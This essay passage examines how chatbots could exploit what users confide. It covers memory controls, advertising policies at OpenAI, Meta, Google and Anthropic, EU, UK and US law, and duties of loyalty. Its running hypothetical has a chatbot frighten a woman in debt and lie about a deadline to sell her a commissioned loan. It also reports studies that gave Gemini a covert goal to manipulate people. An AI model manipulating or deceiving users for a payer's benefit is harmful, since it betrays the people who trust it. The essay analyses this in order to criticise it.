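After confiding in a chatbot, a person can use memory controls to try to stop it from using what they said in later conversations. These controls act on the second link, between what someone says and what the system keeps. They work only if people find them. In Nezhad and colleagues' first session, nobody looked for the settings that turned off memory or the use of conversations for training, although both were in the profile menu, as they are in ChatGPT.

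The privacy panel included shortcuts to both settings. Eight of the ten students then noticed them and five used at least one, but only two turned memory off, and both students seemed unsure what that would do. The others kept it on, mostly because it saved them from repeating instructions or because they expected better answers. In this simulation, "memory" meant the last seven messages, so turning it off made the chatbot forget the conversation in progress. People might be more willing to give up memory of last month's conversations.

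One student stopped disguising personal details after turning off both memory and training. His choice was reasonable if the settings work as he expected, but it shows that a control can increase disclosure. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that a chatbot's promise to forget made people more comfortable talking about loneliness, even though the researchers kept the messages.

Deleting individual memories takes more effort. Zaman and Hoque report that in early 2026 OpenAI's help page told users they were "in control of what ChatGPT remembers", although users had asked for fewer than 5% of the notes in their data. The regular users in Dash and colleagues' study had about 26 notes each on average. *What should AI forget?* (2026) proposes a way to classify and design limits on what AI systems remember. It argues that without such limits, users have to notice what a system should never have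 kept and then fix the problem one memory at a time. Many can't easily do this. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo cite a study of British chatbot users who had trouble understanding privacy features and what those features did.

*What should AI forget?* also describes earlier research in which people thought less of a chatbot with hidden memory and more of one that displayed its memory. A visible list of notes could therefore make users trust a chatbot more, even if they never delete any. Deleting notes also does little to reduce the influence a chatbot has because users trust it.

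### Developers' rules, tests and thresholds

Users wouldn't need to be so vigilant if chatbots didn't try to exploit them. Developers' rules address the fourth link, the motive and freedom to use what people disclose. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment called "No other objectives", which says the company intends its models' replies to benefit users, not to maximize revenue or unhelpful time on the site. A chatbot that chose the woman's loan for the commission would violate it. But the commitment only states the company's intention, so outsiders would need some way to check whether the models follow it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledges that model behaviour alone can't remove every risk.

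A developer can test whether its model manipulates people. In studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal and used another language model to count how many of its replies about public policy contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. The share was 30.3% when they instructed Gemini to use such techniques and 8.8% when they instructed it not to deceive anyone.

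The version that was not explicitly manipulative was often just as influential as the one that was. They changed opinions on policy about equally. In the finance studies, people could stake a small bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. Both versions led more people to do so than printed information did, with no detectable difference between the two. The explicitly manipulative version had an advantage on some other measures, including reversing people's preferences between health supplements. A ban on manipulative techniques is worth having because manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, but a ban may not reduce the number of people who take bad loans.

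Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out what the company will do if a model becomes capable of severe harm, also includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company added it in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, was still the newest on its *Frontier safety* page in July. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a good deal.

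Reaching the threshold wouldn't automatically block a release. The company would develop safeguards, such as further training, monitoring or identity checks, and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then decide whether to release the model. It could consider whether rival models were just as capable and less protected, since one more release would then add little risk. That makes sense for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

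The threshold also fits the woman's case badly. It covers misuse, which Google DeepMind defines as harm by "threat actors", so a company's own use of its chatbot to sell loans would not obviously count. Harm to one household is far below a severe scale, although the same tactic used on millions of households might not be. The tests that Akbulut and colleagues describe pair the model with strangers for a single conversation. A model could pass them and still be more persuasive with someone who had confided in it for six months. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. To test the effect of disclosure, however, a developer would have to give the model something a person had disclosed.

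### When a warning silences someone

Being candid with machines can also help people. Patients have told a computer about symptoms they kept from a physician, and a student with signs of an eating disorder told a virtual interviewer, but not a psychologist, that her periods had stopped. A warning that led her to end the interview would have protected her privacy but could have left her illness undetected.

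The cost of a warning depends on how often disclosure helps and how often somebody exploits it. Suppose that 10,000 people are about to tell a chatbot about a health problem they have told nobody else. If they go ahead, 20% will get advice that leads them to treatment, and 1% will suffer because somebody uses the information against them. A warning silences 5% of them at random:

treatment lost: 10,000 × 5% × 20% = 100 people

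exploitation prevented: 10,000 × 5% × 1% = 5 people

The warning does more good than harm only if being exploited is at least 20 times as bad as missing treatment. This threshold doesn't depend on how many people the warning deters from disclosing, because it deters the same share of those who would be exploited as of those who would be helped. On an app built by a fraudster, exploitation might be more common than help, and the same warning would be well justified. A general warning on every chatbot is therefore hard to justify, but a warning about a particular app or against sharing unnecessary details is much easier to defend.

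A warning would deter some people more than others. Those who confide in a machine because they fear being judged may be the first to stop when it reminds them that somebody could read their words. None of the trials of warnings measured this. In Li, Xiao and Li's study, the quality of people's answers was almost identical with AI-aided editing and with no editing (4.95 and 4.92 out of 8). This suggests that people can remove identifying details without making their answers worse, but the editing suggestions appeared only after they had finished the interview.

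Notices about intent have a drawback too, because they also weaken honest persuasion. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment used facts and evidence to argue, and the notice still halved its effect. A health service whose chatbot encourages people to book a cancer screening might lose some bookings and goodwill by stating that goal. Still, the people who didn't book would have known the chatbot's goal when they decided, and they could have told it about their symptoms before deciding.

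For the woman, the timing of a warning matters as much as its wording. A warning when she typed in her debts, before anyone tried to sell her anything, might have kept her from getting the budget she needed. A notice three weeks later, beside the lender's name, would have reached her when she had a decision to make, but the company that earns the commission would have to display it.

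## Advertising, data access and the law

Whether the woman with the credit card debts would learn that a lender had paid for the loan recommendation depends partly on what the lender bought. It could buy any of these:

- **An advertisement beside the chat.** Users see it whatever they have typed.
- **An advertisement chosen from the chat.** The offer appears below her question about the early shift because the system knows about her debts, but the answer itself doesn't change.
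- **Influence on the answer.** The chatbot names the loan in its own advice because the lender paid.

If the lender paid to influence the chatbot's answer, that would be the hardest kind of advertising to notice, because it looks like the rest of the advice. Hidden payment and the use of secrets are separate problems. A chatbot could be secretly paid to recommend the same loan to everyone without using anything they had confided, and a clearly labelled advertisement could be targeted entirely on what she had confided.

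### ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. They appear on the Free and Go plans but not on the more expensive subscriptions. Each is labeled and normally appears below a reply. OpenAI says that the advertising system is separate from the chat model and that advertisers can't alter the model's answers.

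OpenAI uses what people say in their chats to choose advertisements. Its system considers the current conversation, advertisers' bids, and "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of the conversations where their products may be relevant. If personalization is on, the system can also use past chats and memory. A user who turns personalization off still gets advertisements based on the current chat. Users can avoid advertisements altogether by using a Temporary Chat, paying for a higher plan, or accepting a lower limit on free messages.

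OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, keep advertisements out of conversations about serious financial hardship, grief, loneliness, sensitive health conditions or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention of one of these topics doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation. The woman's budget conversation would probably be protected, but her question three weeks later might not be, since it was about getting through a shift and didn't mention money. The rules apply to the conversation in which the advertisement would appear. They don't make clear whether a debt that ChatGPT remembers from a protected conversation could help select an advertisement in an unprotected one.

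OpenAI lets approved American lenders advertise personal loans but bans advertisements for debt settlement and "debt assistance services". A debt-consolidation loan could fall under either rule. Read literally, the ban would also cover free debt charities, so a person in debt could see advertisements for more credit but none for free advice. Outside the United States, financial advertisements need OpenAI's approval.

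These exclusions could also change. When the tests were about to begin, AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong* reported that OpenAI planned to "expand responsibly" into sensitive topics later.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI to personalize the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms in most regions (Meta, 2025). Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but they can't opt out of this use of their chats (Nusca, 2025, *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*).

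Meta excludes conversations about religion, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership from ad targeting, but not conversations about money. If a user told Meta's chatbot about her insomnia and her debts, the health exclusion should cover the insomnia, but the debts could lead Meta to show her loan advertisements on Instagram.

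Google has different rules for different products. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying answers state that the company does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and will tell users clearly if this changes. The policy may change. *Google Ads Are Coming To Gemini* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a November job listing for a director who would "bring advertising to the Gemini app". The listing calls for commercial content that remains clearly distinguishable, but also for commercial experiences that work "natively" inside the assistant.

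AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search, already shows advertisements. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that Google was extending them to ten more countries in October and, in the United States, to follow-up questions.

That month Google also weakened its promise not to personalize advertisements using content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compares the old wording with the new, which makes an exception for people who let other Google services use that content, if those services support personalized advertising. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who connects Gmail so that Search can suggest restaurants near a hotel she has booked. The booking could then also affect her advertisements. Disconnecting Gmail later doesn't necessarily erase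 what Search has saved.

Anthropic promises no sponsored links beside chats with Claude, no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It objects even to ads kept separate from the answers, because a company that runs them benefits from keeping people in the app. It also argues that advertising tends to spread once a company has revenue targets to meet. Anthropic could still change this policy, and says it would explain why if it did.

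| Service | Advertisements | Chosen from chats? | Paid influence on answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go | Below replies | Yes, including past chats if personalization is on | Ruled out |
| Meta AI | On Meta's platforms | Yes | Not addressed in the 2025 announcement |
| Gemini app | No use of chats for advertising as of October 2026 | No | No advertising policy yet |
| Google AI Mode | Alongside results | Yes, including on follow-up questions in the US | Google promises clear labels |
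| Claude | None | No | Ruled out |

### Who else can see a conversation

OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Under OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, advertisers can in turn tell the company what people have bought from them, which helps it choose and measure advertisements.

An advertiser might still learn something about a person who clicks. For example, a lender could run one advertisement with a hint about people struggling with card debt and another with a hint about comparing interest rates, each linked to a different page. A visitor to the card-debt page has probably been discussing card debt, although the match is imperfect. The lender never sees her chat, but once she enters her name on the page, the lender can connect her to the topic.

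Employees and contractors may see more. Google's reviewers read some Gemini chats to improve the service, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, but a message can still identify the user. If the user turns off activity saving, Google normally keeps new chats for 72 hours.

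The companies also train models on conversations. OpenAI lets users opt out (OpenAI, 2026). Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' questions to its assistant, and in August Anthropic began asking its consumer users for permission to train on their conversations. For apps connected to AI Mode, Google said in 2026 that it trains on summaries, excerpts and inferences that the system draws from a user's inbox, though not directly on the inbox itself, but a summary of a short email may contain the whole email.

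Training on chats is a less direct way to influence a user than memory, because a model trained on millions of chats doesn't normally link what was said to the user who said it. Stored copies of the chats matter more, since a court can demand them.

In May 2025, the judge handling The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The users were not parties to the case. OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after that September, but the court later ordered it to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Police can also obtain records, usually through a warrant or another legal demand to the company. Google's notice lists enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing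 Gemini data.

### The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans two practices that resemble the worst version of the loan recommendation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 a company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk systems and would not change the wording of these two bans.

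The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To enforce it, an authority has to establish that:

1. the system used such a technique;
2. the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. they made a decision that they would not otherwise have made;
4. this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

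The authority doesn't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's decision, because the ban also applies when distortion is only the effect. But the test of significant harm is hard to meet. The chatbot's reply frightened the woman about her job and her husband so that she would borrow before midnight. If she moved £14,000 from cards at 24% to a loan at 11%, she would save about £1,520 over a year after the £300 fee. The ban would probably not apply, even though the chatbot manipulated her, because the loan would leave her better off financially.

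The third requirement is difficult to prove for any one person. Suppose that 30 of every 100 users would take a loan after an honest reply and 42 take it after a frightening one. The frightening reply caused 12 loans, but nobody can tell which 12. For any one borrower, the chance that it made the difference is only:

12 ÷ 42 ≈ 29%

A court would reject each borrower's claim if the borrower had to show it was more likely true than not. An authority with the company's records could have a stronger case, because the ban also covers effects on groups.

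The ban on exploitation applies, even without a manipulative technique, when a system exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts someone's behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This ban seems to fit the woman's case better, but the Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example of an economic situation, and she may have a job and a home. Insomnia or a fear of her husband's reaction would not obviously count. However, the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines give the example of an AI system that targets people in dire financial situations with predatory financial products.

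The preamble also states that common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not manipulative in themselves. An accurate, labelled advertisement for a fair loan would therefore probably be legal even if the system chose it because she was desperate.

### Data protection and sensitive profiling

Data protection law applies whether or not an advertisement worked. The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires companies to demonstrate a lawful reason for using personal data. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

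The regulation gives extra protection to data about health, religion, politics, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use it. Meta's excluded topics closely follow this list, and neither includes debt. The woman's insomnia may therefore receive more protection than her £14,000 debt, even though a lender would find the debt more useful to know about.

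In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal a protected characteristic can receive the same protection as data which reveal it directly. If a chatbot used a user's messages about debt and sleep to infer an anxiety disorder, that inference could be health data even if the user never mentioned anxiety. In 2023 the court ruled against Meta, holding that a social network's commercial interest could not justify personalized advertising without users' consent. It ruled against Meta again in 2024, holding that the company could not use all the personal data it held for advertising without any limit on time or type. The 2024 ruling matters for chatbots that store years of conversations.

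The *Digital Services Act* (2022) goes further by banning online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses these protected kinds of data, even if the user consents. A regulator would have to show that the platform used the data this way, which may require access to its advertising system. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

The ban doesn't cover debt, for the same reason as the older law. It may not cover chatbots either, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public. Facebook clearly fits this definition, but an assistant in a private conversation doesn't. Companies could also argue that choosing an advertisement based on the current message is not profiling, just as a newspaper isn't profiling anyone when it prints a loan advertisement beside an article about debt. That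 comparison is weaker when the system also uses memories of earlier conversations, because it is then evaluating a particular person.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI on such data. The proposal would not have added debt to the protected list.

### American state laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was a response to fears that companion chatbots were harming children and people at risk of suicide. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which might include a general assistant with memory. As enacted, the law requires operators to:

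- disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human;
- maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

Someone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction and for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They have to prove the violation and the injury, but not intent to manipulate. The law wouldn't apply to the loan recommendation, because the woman is an adult who knows she is talking to a machine, and SB 243 doesn't restrict using what people confide to a chatbot for advertising.

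New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces it.

A less famous Utah law comes closer to addressing the problem. Since May 2025, companies that offer mental health chatbots there may not use what a person types to decide whether to show her an advertisement, which product to promote or how to present it. They must clearly label any advertisement in the conversation and disclose any sponsorship. The state can enforce the law without proving that anyone was harmed. But the law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, so a company with a budgeting app could probably still do what the law prohibits.

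Many state privacy laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, but mostly when it relies on their activity across different companies' services. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these laws apply when it gives marketing partners coded email addresses and other identifiers to promote its own products. The laws may not cover advertisements that OpenAI shows in ChatGPT based on ChatGPT conversations, because the data never leaves the company.

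The future of the state laws is also uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself repeal any of them.

### The loan recommendation in Britain

The woman's debt is in pounds, so she probably lives in Britain, where neither the EU's AI Act nor its Digital Services Act protects her. Her best protection may be ordinary consumer law. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaches.

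If the chatbot's reply is accurate but hides the lender's payment, the authority could treat this as a misleading omission. The authority would generally need to show that the omission was likely to change an average consumer's decision, which is easier than proving that it changed hers. The frightening reply could count as aggressive if it put her under undue influence. Lying about the midnight deadline to rush her would be unlawful in any case.

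Financial regulation could also stop the recommendation before she saw it. A business that is paid to introduce people to lenders usually needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority. A large chatbot company could get permission or work with a firm that has it, so this rule is a bigger obstacle for a careless company than for a determined one.

Under the UK GDPR, a user can object to direct marketing, and the company must then stop using her data for it, including for related profiling. This right is useful only if she knows what the company is doing. The company may have broken no rule if it shows her a labelled advertisement with honest terms, has a lawful basis for using her data and never receives an objection, even if it chose the moment because of what she confided.

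### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have legal protection similar to those with a doctor or lawyer. Such protection, called privilege, prevents a court from forcing someone to reveal a confidential conversation. The argument for it is that people need frank help and may not ask for it if a legal opponent could later read their questions. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1996 when it recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts.

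American courts have not automatically extended existing legal privileges to conversations with chatbots. Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, used Claude to create documents about his defence, and in February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities, so Heppner could not rely on the conversations being confidential.

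The main objection is that a privilege would hide evidence from people who have a fair claim to it. If the woman and her husband divorced, his lawyer might ask for her chats to learn about her debts. Privilege would keep the chats secret, even though he might have to pay part of what she owes. It could also help companies conceal how their chatbots had treated users. When Altman proposed the privilege, OpenAI was resisting the New York Times's demands for conversations, so it had a direct interest in the idea. A narrower privilege could cover only requests for medical, psychological or legal help, and let users waive it when they sue the company.

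Legal privilege also wouldn't protect users from persuasion by the company. It would restrict what courts could demand, but the company could still use the same conversation to choose a loan advertisement.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would restrict the company itself. Doctors and lawyers must put the interests of their patients and clients ahead of their own, and may not exploit what they learn in confidence. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some companies that collect personal data should owe their users similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Their proposed duty would prohibit companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of people who trust them.

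Such a duty depends on the relationship, not the kind of information, so it would cover the debt that the data protection rules leave out. The company could still suggest a loan if that was the best advice, but it could not use the woman's fear of discovery to sell her a worse one, even if she had accepted its terms and conditions.

Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and a business funded by advertising profits from practices that loyalty to users would forbid, whereas a doctor can earn a living without exploiting her patients' secrets. Khan and Pozen fear that a vague duty would leave the business model in place while making it look more trustworthy. Lawmakers could answer part of this objection by stating that the duty to users comes first and by banning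 particular conflicts of interest, such as commissions on financial recommendations.

Enforcement would still be hard when several recommendations are defensible. If two loans have identical terms and, in 80% of conversations, a chatbot recommends the one that pays a commission, each answer is reasonable on its own. An auditor could find the bias only by comparing many conversations, or by running the same questions through the system with and without the commission.
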